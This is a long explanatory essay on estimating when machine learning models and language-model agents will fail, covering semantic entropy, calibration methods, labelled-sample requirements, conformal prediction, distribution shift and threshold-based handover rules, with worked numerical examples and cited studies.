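Suppose ten samples for Marie Curie's country of birth give "Poland" six times, "She was born in Poland" twice and "France" twice. Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 1.37 bits. Grouping by meaning leaves shares of 0.8 and 0.2, with an entropy of 0.72 bits. (Some versions weight the groups by the model's probabilities instead of counting answers.)

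Semantic entropy measures disagreement among answers sampled from one model. The answers can differ because the model picks each word with some randomness. Like an ensemble's disagreement, semantic entropy misses consistent mistakes. If the model wrongly answers "France" all ten times, its semantic entropy is zero.

### Clear and ambiguous questions

A model's answers can also differ because the question has more than one correct answer. "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" could refer to an anagram or to dyslexia. If a model gives each answer half the time, its semantic entropy is one bit, even though both answers may be correct.

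*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested six uncertainty measures on five language models with up to 14 billion parameters. The error rate rose strongly with semantic entropy on clear questions, but was similar at low and high entropy on ambiguous ones.

They then trained a second model to predict ambiguity and used its output to adjust the error predictions. To measure ranking, they calculated how much the accuracy of the remaining answers improved as they rejected the most uncertain ones. On their scale, 0 is the same as rejecting at random and 1 is perfect. The table shows results for one of the models, Qwen3-14B, on AmbigQA, where over half the questions are ambiguous, and TriviaQA, where about 16% are.

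| Measure | AmbigQA | AmbigQA, with ambiguity | TriviaQA | TriviaQA, with ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| All six measures together | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Information about ambiguity helped semantic entropy most. Without it, the probability of the most likely answer ranked errors better than semantic entropy on both datasets. Ambiguity information added little when the predictor used all six measures. The figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose their training settings using the same questions they tested on.

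A third dataset has yes-or-no questions, some with conflicting evidence, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. The graders accepted either answer to an ambiguous question, so every model got all of those right. Semantic entropy was barely better than random rejection on this dataset, with a score of 0.09. The dataset has only 100 test questions, but the result shows that uncertainty can fail to predict error because of how failure is defined.

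The adjusted predictions rank answers better, but they don't look like sound probabilities. For the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", semantic entropy alone gave a predicted error of 73.8%. Accounting for ambiguity lowered this to 0.0%, although the ambiguity model gave the question only a 53% chance of being ambiguous. The study measured ranking and did not test whether predicted errors match actual error rates.

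### Failing programs with low entropy

When a model writes code, its probabilities describe how predictable each piece of text is, while correctness depends on what the finished program does. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) gives an example of two programs for the same task. One compared every pair of elements in a list and passed its tests, while the other compared only neighbouring elements and failed. The model's average confidence in the text was about the same for both.

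The researchers tested 23 scores on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Six used only the model's reaction to the task, before it wrote any code. The other 17 used the generated program. These included token probabilities, disagreement among up to ten sampled programs, and ratings by another language model. A program counted as a failure if it didn't pass the task's tests.

On two sets of short programming tasks, the best of the 17 scores had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70, depending on the model and the task set. Which score was best also varied. Ratings by another language model had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.63.

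Failing programs often had high confidence and low entropy throughout. On one task set, CodeLlama's average token confidence was 0.962 for passing programs and 0.956 for failing ones. Looking at only the least confident tenth of each program's tokens didn't reliably reveal the errors either.

Rejecting uncertain programs still helped in some settings. On the second set of short tasks, CodeLlama passed 46% of the time overall, but 66% of the time on the tenth of programs with the highest confidence. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 harder tasks, the same selection did worse than choosing at random. CodeLlama passed 6.5% of those tasks and another model, QwenCoder, passed 8.2%, so 114 programs chosen at random would include about seven that passed for CodeLlama and nine for QwenCoder. The 114 programs with the highest confidence from each model included none that passed.

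Further training can raise confidence without improving the ranking. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared the OpenCoder model before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Average confidence in failing programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92, but the AUROC stayed close to 0.5.

CodeLlama's average token confidence was above 0.9 on the short tasks, but it passed them 46% of the time, so its confidence was a poor estimate of its chance of passing. Rescaling the confidence to match the observed pass rates cut the Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248. But a constant prediction of 46% for every program also has a Brier score of 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.248, so although the rescaled confidence was nearly calibrated, it gave almost no information about which programs would fail.

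These models are much smaller than today's leading models, and the two that ranked programs backwards on BigCodeBench failed more than 90% of its tasks. The results don't show how well uncertainty would find the rarer errors of a stronger model.

### Uncertainty during long tasks

A language model can also work as an agent, taking many steps and using tools before it answers. Early warning that a run will fail would let an operator stop it and avoid paying for the remaining steps. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether uncertainty gives that warning.

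Researchers gave five open-weight models, from 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, difficult questions that required searching the web. Each model tried each question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt. At every step, they recorded the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100, and four measures based on token probabilities.

Stated confidence separated failures from successes well at the end of a run, with an average AUROC of 0.85. None of the five measures exceeded 0.60 halfway through a run, and all were still below 0.70 when it was 90% complete. A classifier trained on all five measures did no better than stated confidence alone. Asking for confidence in two other ways gave the same pattern.

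An operator would have even less information than these figures suggest, because the researchers located the halfway point after each run had finished. During a run, nobody knows how many steps remain.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. In one run, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried and dropped several searches, then rose to 95% after it found the right person. The early figures were based on searches it later abandoned, so they were a poor guide to the final answer.

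Such changes of direction were common. The researchers searched the agents' text for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found at least one in 87% of runs on the hardest English search questions. The correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15 up to the last change of direction, then rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps later. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the last change also tends to come late in a run, when the agent has more evidence.

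Semantic entropy was useful too, but only after the agent had finished all eight attempts. Computing it from how often each answer appeared gave an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.84 for the two models tested. On expert-level academic questions, this was better than stated confidence. Weighting the answers by token probabilities was much worse, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.75.

The study also found that calibration was poor, even at the end of a run. Halfway through a run, average stated confidence was 77%, but only 31% of runs succeeded. At the end, average confidence was still 65%. The expected calibration errors, 0.46 and 0.34, are as large as the gaps between average confidence and the success rate, so the agents were overconfident at practically every confidence level. The final score ranked runs well, but an operator who took a stated 65% as the chance of success would have been far too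 optimistic.

Early confidence was more useful for coding agents. On 89 command-line tasks, confidence scores from three of the models had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through, and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that a coding agent's early actions matter more because they change files that later steps depend on, while a web search leaves nothing to undo. The coding agents also changed direction less often.

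## Can labelled data turn a score into a failure probability that lasts?

The web-search agents ended their runs with an average stated confidence of 65%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. An operator could check past runs for the failure rate at each level of final confidence, and use that rate instead of the agent's stated confidence. The same method works for any score, including one that isn't a probability.

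Suppose a developer runs MC dropout on 1,000 held-out labelled photos and groups them by the standard deviation of the chosen label's probability.

| Standard deviation | Photos | Errors | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 600 | 24 | 4% |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 300 | 36 | 12% |
| Above 0.15 | 100 | 40 | 40% |

A new photo with a standard deviation of 0.1 belongs in the middle row, so its estimated failure probability is 12%. In general, the developer replaces each score s with

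r(s) = P(failure | score = s).

The new scores are calibrated by definition, because a photo receives 12% only if the model fails on 12% of photos with the same original score. In practice the developer has to estimate r from labelled cases. As with a failure head, these must be cases the base model wasn't trained on, and they must come from the same distribution as the cases the operator will meet.

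### Four ways to fit the map

The table above is an example of histogram binning, which divides the scores into fixed ranges and assigns each score the failure rate of its range. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, point out that this can damage a good score. Photos with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.14 both get 12%, so the operator can no longer rank them. The ranking of two bins can even reverse if the one with higher scores happens to have a lower failure rate.

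Isotonic regression uses the data to choose bins so that the failure rate never falls as the score rises. It starts with each case in its own group, then merges neighbouring groups wherever the lower-scored one has the higher failure rate. For example, seven photos in order of increasing uncertainty might have labels that are right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong and wrong. The third label is wrong but the next two are right, so the method merges those three photos into one group. The resulting failure probabilities are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1.

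Isotonic regression creates ties but never reverses the order of two cases. Berta and colleagues prove that on the data used for fitting, it leaves the AUROC the same or raises it. For the seven photos, the AUROC rises from 0.83 to 0.92 because two pairs in the wrong order become ties. The calibration error on those data is exactly zero, but only because the method sets each value to the failure rate in the same data. The developer needs another set of labelled cases to test the result. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) also warns that isotonic regression overfits more easily than simpler methods.

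Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, A and B:

failure probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A × score + B))).

If the score is already a probability, the developer can first convert it to log-odds, as *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) does. The cases stay in the same order as long as A is positive. The curve needs less data than isotonic regression because it has only two numbers to fit. However, Berta and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee calibration. If the true relationship between score and failure probability has a different shape, more data won't fix the resulting error.

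Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, T. For a classifier, it divides every label's raw score by T before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the network less confident, and the chosen label never changes. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applies the method to a language model that states one confidence per answer, by raising the odds of being right to the power 1/T. At T = 2, a confidence of 99% becomes 91%, and 90% becomes 75%. The answers stay in the same order of confidence, so the risk-coverage curve doesn't change.

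With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change the order of predictions ranked by confidence. Suppose a classifier gives one photo probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19, and another 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. At T = 2, the top-class confidence falls to 0.47 for the first photo and 0.52 for the second, so the second now ranks higher. The first photo's confidence falls more because two other labels have substantial probability, compared with only one for the second photo.

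| Method | What it fits | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning | One failure rate per bin | Creates ties and can reverse bins |
| Isotonic regression | Failure rates that never fall | Creates ties |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | None if A is positive |
| Temperature scaling, one confidence | One number | None |
| Temperature scaling, three or more labels | One number | Can reorder some cases |

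These reorderings are usually minor. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* tested temperature scaling on three network designs with CIFAR-100. The scaling consistently reduced calibration error but hardly changed the excess AURC. Ensembles of five networks improved the excess AURC most, because averaging their predictions can change which photos look uncertain.

### What separates two calibrated scores

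Once the developer has used labelled data to map them, an MC dropout spread, an ensemble's vote share and a failure head's output each give the failure rate among cases with that score. They can still differ in how finely they separate cases by risk.

In the running example, the model fails on 5% of the 800 easy photos and 30% of the 200 hard ones. The easy photos include 100 night photos, of which it fails on 20%, and 700 day photos, of which it fails on 2.9%. Three different mappings from score to failure probability are all calibrated on these photos. A score that is the same for every photo maps to 0.10, one that separates easy from hard maps to 0.05 and 0.30, and one that also separates the easy night photos from the easy day photos maps to 0.029, 0.20 and 0.30.

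A group with failure rate r has an average squared error of r(1 − r), so the Brier scores are 0.090 for the constant score, 0.080 for the score with two values and 0.077 for the score with three. No map based on the constant score alone can achieve 0.077, because that score is the same for every photo.

For the same reason, mapping can't separate safe cases from risky ones that have the same score. The mutual information of an ensemble is zero when all members are confident and agree, and also when they all give the same two labels 50% each. If 900 photos of the first kind fail at 2% and 100 of the second kind fail at 50%, zero mutual information maps to a failure probability of 6.8%. That is correct for the 1,000 photos together, but too high for the first kind and much too low for the second.

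### How many labelled cases a small probability needs

An operator may want to act without checking only if the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. Suppose the developer has n labelled cases at the lowest score level, and the model got all of them right. If the failure probability there is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

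(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. To support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs about 4,700 cases.

These cases must all have the same score level, so if only a tenth of photos score that low, the developer has to label about 30,000 photos to get 3,000. The cases must also be independent, which rules out using 3,000 consecutive frames from one video. If the developer wants 95% confidence that the bounds for ten score levels all hold, a simple correction raises the requirement to about 5,300 failure-free cases per level.

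The model's true failure rate also has to be considerably lower than the rate the developer wants to support. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the model has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

With less data, the fitting methods still produce an estimate, but little evidence may support it. If the model is right about all of the 100 lowest-scored photos, isotonic regression gives them a failure probability of zero. Berta and colleagues avoid this with Laplace smoothing, which adds a few imaginary cases to each group. Adding one failure and one success makes the estimate 1/102, or about 1%, while the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 3%.

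Platt scaling can give the same photos a failure probability of 0.1% because it extends a curve fitted mostly to errors at higher scores. That estimate may be right, but only labelled cases at the low scores can confirm it.

Larger probabilities take fewer cases to estimate. Measuring a 5% failure rate to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 cases. Small samples also make it hard to tell whether the mapping has worked. Suppose a perfectly calibrated score is tested on ten bins of 100 cases, each with a true failure rate close to 10%. The observed rates will differ from the true ones by about 2.4 percentage points on average, so the measured calibration error will be about 0.024 even though the true error is zero.

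### Conformal prediction and selective-risk bounds

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds for any sample size and any base model, however badly calibrated. It outputs a prediction set instead of a single label. To get sets that contain the right label 90% of the time, the developer can proceed as follows:

1. For each of 999 held-out photos, calculate one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label.
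2. Sort the 999 values and take the 900th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new photo, include every label for which one minus its probability is no higher than the threshold.

If the new photo is exchangeable with the other 999, the value for its true label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The set contains the true label if that value ranks in the first 900, which has at least a 90% chance of happening.

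That 90% is an average over all photos. If 80% of photos are easy and 20% are hard, sets that contain the right label for 95% of the easy photos and 70% of the hard ones meet the guarantee exactly, since 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. Sets with only one label can be wrong more than 10% of the time. Suppose 600 of 1,000 sets contain one label, and the other 400 are larger and always include the right one. All 100 misses are then among the single-label sets, so 17% of those are wrong. The guarantee also requires choosing the error level before seeing the photo, so it doesn't apply if an operator tries to get a probability for one photo by finding the level at which its set shrinks to one label.

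A selective-risk bound is an upper limit on the failure rate among the predictions a system accepts. To calculate it, the developer fixes an uncertainty threshold and counts the errors among held-out cases below it. With 30 errors in 3,000 accepted photos, the observed rate is 1% and the 95% upper bound is about 1.4%. If the developer tried 20 thresholds on the same photos and picked the best, a simple correction for that search raises the bound to about 1.6%.

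Unlike the conformal guarantee, this bound is about failure, but it still covers a whole group. The 3,000 accepted photos could consist of 2,800 day photos with 14 errors and 200 night photos with 16. The model would then fail on 8% of the night photos, while the 1.4% bound would still be correct for the whole group. A developer can calculate a separate bound for night photos, but would have only 200 cases to base it on. No method can give a useful guarantee for a single new photo without further assumptions.

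### Giving epistemic uncertainty a checkable meaning

The mapped score combines every source of error. An operator may also want to know whether a better model could avoid the failures, which epistemic uncertainty is supposed to indicate. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes how to test claims about epistemic uncertainty against data.

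In their example, a model predicts from X-rays whether a bone will need a cast, and it gives every scan in one group a probability of 50%. The scans could all be ambiguous, so that doctors would be split evenly on each of them. Or half could clearly need a cast and half clearly not, and the model can't tell which is which. Half the scans need a cast in either case, so the 50% is calibrated in both.

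One label per scan can't distinguish the two cases, but two independent labels per scan can. If the scans are ambiguous, two doctors will disagree about half of them. If the scans are clear, two doctors will never disagree. Let p be the share of doctors who would recommend a cast for a particular scan. Then, over the whole group,

P(two labels differ) = average of 2p(1 − p),

variance of p = P(both say "cast") − P(one says "cast")².

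The variance is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the ambiguous scans and 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the clear ones.

Higher-order calibration generalises this. The model outputs a distribution over possible values of p, as an ensemble or MC dropout does. It is higher-order calibrated if, among all cases given the same distribution, the true values of p follow that distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the model's aleatoric uncertainty then equals the average true randomness of those cases. Its epistemic uncertainty equals the variation in their true values of p.

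The developer can group cases by the model's output, collect k labels for each case and record how often each combination of labels occurs. Two labels per case are enough to estimate a measure of randomness based on p(1 − p), but estimating the full distribution takes more. With two possible answers, the remaining error after k labels can be as large as 1/√k, on a scale from 0 to 2, so reducing it to 0.1 takes 100 labels per case. The number of cases needed also grows quickly with the number of possible answers. With two labels per case, the proved bound for an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence is about 1,000 cases per group for yes-or-no questions and about 8,200 for questions with ten possible answers.

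Ahdritz and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, each labelled by at least 50 people. They calibrated a network on half the images and tested it on the other half, in 100 groups defined by the predicted class and its probability. The estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as the number of labels grew, with a clear gain beyond two. The images with the largest epistemic share were mostly familiar objects at odd angles or in close-up, which people recognised easily, while those with the largest aleatoric share were mostly blurred or ambiguous.

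This test treats disagreement among people as the true randomness. That is appropriate if a failure means disagreeing with a randomly chosen person, but less so if the photo shows a definite animal that people find hard to recognise. Many outcomes also happen only once, so they have no second independent label. Ahdritz and colleagues give health outcomes as an example.

Higher-order calibration doesn't change the failure probability. The X-ray model is wrong half the time in either case, so an operator deciding whether to trust it today should use 50%. The extra labels show whether training a better model on the same scans could help.

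### When the mix of cases changes

Everything so far assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. A calibrated score can become miscalibrated when the distribution changes, even if the model is as good as before.

Take the 800 easy photos, which all have a score of 5% and include 100 night photos. In winter, night photos come to make up half of the group. Its failure rate is now

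0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2.9% = 11.4%.

The classifier still fails on 20% of the night photos and 2.9% of the day photos, but the operator who reads the score as a 5% chance of failure now sees more than twice as many errors as expected. Conformal guarantees fail in the same way. If the prediction sets contain the right label for 95% of easy photos and 70% of hard ones, and half of the new photos are hard, the sets contain it 82.5% of the time overall instead of 90%.

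The developer can correct this kind of shift without new labels if someone records which photos were taken at night. One option is to reweight the old labelled photos so that night photos count for half. The new estimate of 11.4% is less precise than the original 5%, because 100 night photos now make up half its weight. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7.5% to 15.4%, compared with 3.5% to 6.5% for the original. The other option is to use separate scores from the start, 20% for night photos and 2.9% for the rest, which remain correct whatever the mix. Multicalibration would require these separate scores if night photos were one of its classes.

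Other shifts change the failure rates themselves. Suppose the mix of photos stays the same, but a dirty lens doubles the failure rate on night photos to 40%. The group's failure rate rises to 7.5%, so both the 5% score and the more detailed 20% score are wrong. Reweighting doesn't help, because the share of night photos hasn't changed. Finding the correct rate requires new labels or knowledge of how a dirty lens affects the classifier.

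### Recalibrated scores under shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparative study of this problem. They fitted temperature scaling on ordinary validation data, then distorted the test images with 16 effects such as blur and noise, each at five strengths. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, replacing some of its input categories with random ones. The table shows the median expected calibration error across the distortions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the distortions exceeded.

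| Data | Single network | Temperature scaling | MC dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| Ad clicks, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| Ad clicks, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 |

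Temperature scaling still helped on the distorted images, but it lost much of its benefit as the distortions became more harmful. On the advertising data it was worse than no correction. Ensembles held up best on images, though their error on CIFAR-10 also tripled between the median and the upper quartile. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good calibration on ordinary test data does not usually carry over to shifted data.

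Artificial distortions may not resemble the shifts operators encounter. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with mostly natural shifts, such as new hospitals, scanners and regions. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, and ensembles were better calibrated than their members.

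Roschewitz and colleagues found that the most effective correction for a single network was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the recalibration data, about one for every ten ordinary labelled images. This improved calibration under shift even for medical scans, which look nothing like the textures, but often made it worse on familiar images. A likely explanation is that the textures lower the network's confidence everywhere. This helps on unfamiliar images, where networks tend to be overconfident, but leaves the network underconfident on familiar ones.

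They found a similar trade-off for ensembles. Applying temperature scaling after averaging the members' predictions, as earlier studies of ensembles had recommended, usually gave better results on familiar data, but scaling each member before averaging worked better under shift. A developer therefore has to choose between the two partly by guessing how much the data will change.

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, looked at inputs much further from the training data. They generated points in two dimensions from a formula, so they knew the true probability of each of the two classes at every point. They compared four neural methods, including an ensemble and MC dropout, with two Bayesian methods that don't use neural networks. All six were reasonably well calibrated on ordinary test points.

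Most training points lay within about 30 units of the centre. At 80 units or more, the ensemble and MC dropout usually gave one class a probability close to 1, with almost no spread. The Gaussian process, one of the two Bayesian methods, gave both classes about 50% with high uncertainty. Grefsrud and colleagues suggest that the ReLU units in the neural networks cause the near-certainty. Far from the data, such a network becomes a linear function of its input, so the gap between the two classes' raw scores keeps growing with distance, and softmax turns that gap into a probability close to 1. This can happen in every member of an ensemble, so the members may all agree.

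Held-out data could not have corrected these predictions. Predictions with a confidence near 1 rarely fail on ordinary points, so a map fitted to those points would assign the same low failure rate to the distant points. The study covers only simple artificial data, and its authors warn against generalising from it. In one variant, where the two classes were identical, even the Gaussian process lost its high uncertainty as the training data grew.

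### Can unlabelled data reveal the new failure rate?

After a shift, an operator usually has plenty of new cases but no correct answers for them. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no one can determine a classifier's accuracy on such cases without assumptions about the shift, even with complete knowledge of the old labelled distribution and the new unlabelled one. The assumptions have to be strong enough to determine the probability of each label for each new input, and anyone who knew those probabilities could also build the best possible classifier.

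Suppose a classifier labels an animal a cat if it has pointed ears and a dog otherwise. In the labelled data, 450 of 500 cats and 150 of 500 dogs have pointed ears, so the classifier mislabels 50 cats and 150 dogs, an error rate of 20%. In a new, unlabelled batch of 1,000 photos, 800 of the animals have pointed ears.

One assumption, called covariate shift, is that an animal with pointed ears is as likely to be a cat as before. The classifier was wrong on 25% of the animals with pointed ears and 12.5% of the others, so it should now make 200 errors on the first group and 25 on the second, or 225 in total. Another assumption, called label shift, is that cats and dogs look the same as before but their numbers have changed. For 800 animals to have pointed ears, the batch must contain about 833 cats and 167 dogs. The classifier should then get about 83 cats and 50 dogs wrong, or 133 animals in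 total.

The error rate is 22.5% under the first assumption and 13.3% under the second, but the unlabelled photos are the same in both cases. A method that estimates the error rate correctly for one kind of shift must therefore get it wrong for the other.

Estimates of the error rate on new data can still be good when the shift resembles those used to develop the method. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old labelled cases below it equals the error rate on those cases. They then estimate the error rate on new data as the share of new cases below the same threshold. Suppose the model misclassified 10% of the old photos, and 10% had a confidence below 0.6. If 18% of the new photos are below 0.6, the estimated error rate is 18%. On a range of image and text datasets, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. But it would miss the distant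 points in Grefsrud and colleagues' experiment, where confidence is high because the inputs are unfamiliar. Methods that need calibrated scores on the new data do worse, and checking that calibration requires labels for that data. Kirsch and Gal found the same circularity in ensemble disagreement.

A modest number of new labels can show whether the failure rate at a given score has changed, which unlabelled cases can't. The developer could label 200 randomly chosen new photos with a score of 5% and refit the map if the model got 16 or more wrong. If the failure rate is still 5%, this check gives a false alarm about 4% of the time. If the rate has risen to 11.4%, the check detects the change about 95% of the time. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 would usually go unnoticed, because 200 photos would most likely contain no failures at either rate.

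## Does a decision need a probability or only an alarm?

Confirming a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 takes thousands of labelled cases, and the result may no longer hold if the mix of cases changes. An operator who only has to choose between acting on a prediction and handing it to a person could avoid this problem by treating the uncertainty score as an alarm and handing over any prediction that scores above a threshold.

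Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020), in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, recommend using uncertainty as an alarm in self-driving cars. They argue that a fault is either present or absent, so a continuous uncertainty score is useful only for detecting it. The developer lists the faults that matter, such as mistaking a car for a pedestrian, sets thresholds for them, and counts how many the alarm detects in a test set. The developer doesn't have to work out what a particular score, such as 0.3, means.

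The share of faults detected corresponds to diagnostic coverage in ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. Semiconductor Engineering's page *ISO 26262* defines diagnostic coverage as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control. In the 1,000-photo example, an alarm on the 200 hard photos has 60% coverage, whether those photos score 0.02 or 0.30.

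Engineers mostly use such run-time checks for random hardware failures, where a part fails under conditions that seem the same as when it worked. Software failures are systematic, meaning that the same input gives the same output. Engineers can therefore reproduce a fault and fix it, so it makes little sense to measure how often it occurs.

A neural network is software, but Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that its errors resemble random hardware failures. If a pedestrian moves slightly in the image, the network may give a different answer. Engineers can't predict which small changes will have this effect, just as they can't know the state of every atom in a chip. The analogy is a good reason to measure how often a network fails, but it doesn't make the failures independent. A network that misses a pedestrian in one video frame may well miss the same pedestrian in the next.

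### Chow's rule

The case for probabilities is that an operator can use them to weigh the loss from a failure against the loss from a handover. Suppose a missed failure has a loss of 100 and a handover has a loss of 1. Acting on a prediction with failure probability p has an average loss of 100p, so the operator should hand over whenever p is above 1%. In general, the threshold is the handover loss divided by the failure loss. This is Chow's rule, published in 1970. The handover loss can differ from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). If the driver is distracted and the handover loss is 5, the threshold rises to 5%.

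*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold each case's probability is on, not its exact value. With a threshold of 1%, the decision is the same whether a case scores 20% or 60%.

The score does have to be accurate near 1%, and it must not put much riskier cases below 1%. If a case has a 2% chance of failure but scores 0.5%, acting on it gives an expected loss of 2 instead of 1. If the chance of failure is 20% and the case still scores 0.5%, the expected loss is 20. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are far off.

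A developer can also find the threshold without treating the score as a probability, by trying every threshold on labelled cases and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. But if risk rises with the score, that threshold is the score at which the failure rate reaches 1%, so the developer has in effect measured the failure probability at that one score. If the cost of a failure later drops to 20, the operator should hand over only when the probability of failure is above 5%. An operator with calibrated probabilities can move the threshold directly, but if the system gives only an alarm, the developer has to go back to the labelled cases to find the new threshold.

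Some decisions need only a ranking. If a reviewer has time to check exactly 50 photos a day, the reviewer should check the 50 riskiest, whatever their probabilities of failure. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, study this problem, in which the system must accept a given share of cases with as few errors as possible. They also study the reverse, in which it must accept as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate below a limit. A good ranking shows which cases to accept first in both problems, but in the second the developer also needs labelled cases to find where the error rate reaches the limit.

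*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same logic to language models. It proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points. If the model has probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t). This is positive exactly when p exceeds t, so the model only has to decide whether to answer and never has to state a probability.

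*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports the first single language model successfully trained to follow different accuracy targets stated in the prompt. The model should be right on at least the target share of the questions it answers. This is a weaker requirement than applying the target as a threshold to each question. If the model has a 99% chance of being right on half of the questions it answers and an 82% chance on the other half, it meets a 90% target on average, although Chow's rule would have it decline the second half. If a model did apply each threshold correctly, a user could also estimate its probability of being right by repeating a question at different targets and seeing where it stops answering.

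### How many alarms are real?

Diagnostic coverage leaves out false alarms. An alarm that sounds for every prediction has a coverage of 100%.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions and 1% of them fail. An alarm detects 90% of the failures and also sounds for 10% of the correct predictions. It therefore sounds for 90 failures and 990 correct predictions, so only 90 / 1,080 = 8.3% of alarms indicate a failure. Of the 8,920 predictions without an alarm, 10 fail, or about 0.1%.

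Whether the operator should act on such an alarm depends on the costs. The table gives the total cost for the 10,000 predictions, with each handover costing 1.

| Cost of a missed failure | Ignore every alarm | Hand over at every alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 2,080 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,180 |

If a failure costs 100, Chow's threshold is 1%, and an 8.3% chance of failure is well above it. If a failure costs 10, the threshold is 10%, so the operator is better off ignoring the alarm. The alarm's coverage is 90% in both rows.

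Improving the base model can also make an alarm useless. If only 0.1% of predictions fail and the alarm works as before, it sounds for 9 failures and 999 correct predictions. The chance that an alarm is real falls to 0.9%, below the threshold even when a failure costs 100.

### Alarms in a driving simulator

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested alarms on a simulated car steered by a neural network. The uncertainty score was the variance of the network's output across dropout passes or ensemble members. A failure meant that the car left the track. This happened 265 times, either in bad weather or darkness or because the researchers had put a faulty network in control.

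The failure here is unsafe driving, not a wrong output. One bad steering angle may do no harm if the next one corrects it, while a series of small errors can take the car off the track. So even a calibrated probability that a steering angle is wrong would not be the probability of leaving the track. Grewal and colleagues didn't need either probability. They used scores from normal sunny driving to set each threshold, with an expected false-alarm rate of 1% for MC dropout and 0.1% for the ensembles.

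The table shows averages over three test sets and over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Method | Failures detected | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| MC dropout, 32 passes | 92% | 37% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 94% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 96% | 79% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 94% | 96% |

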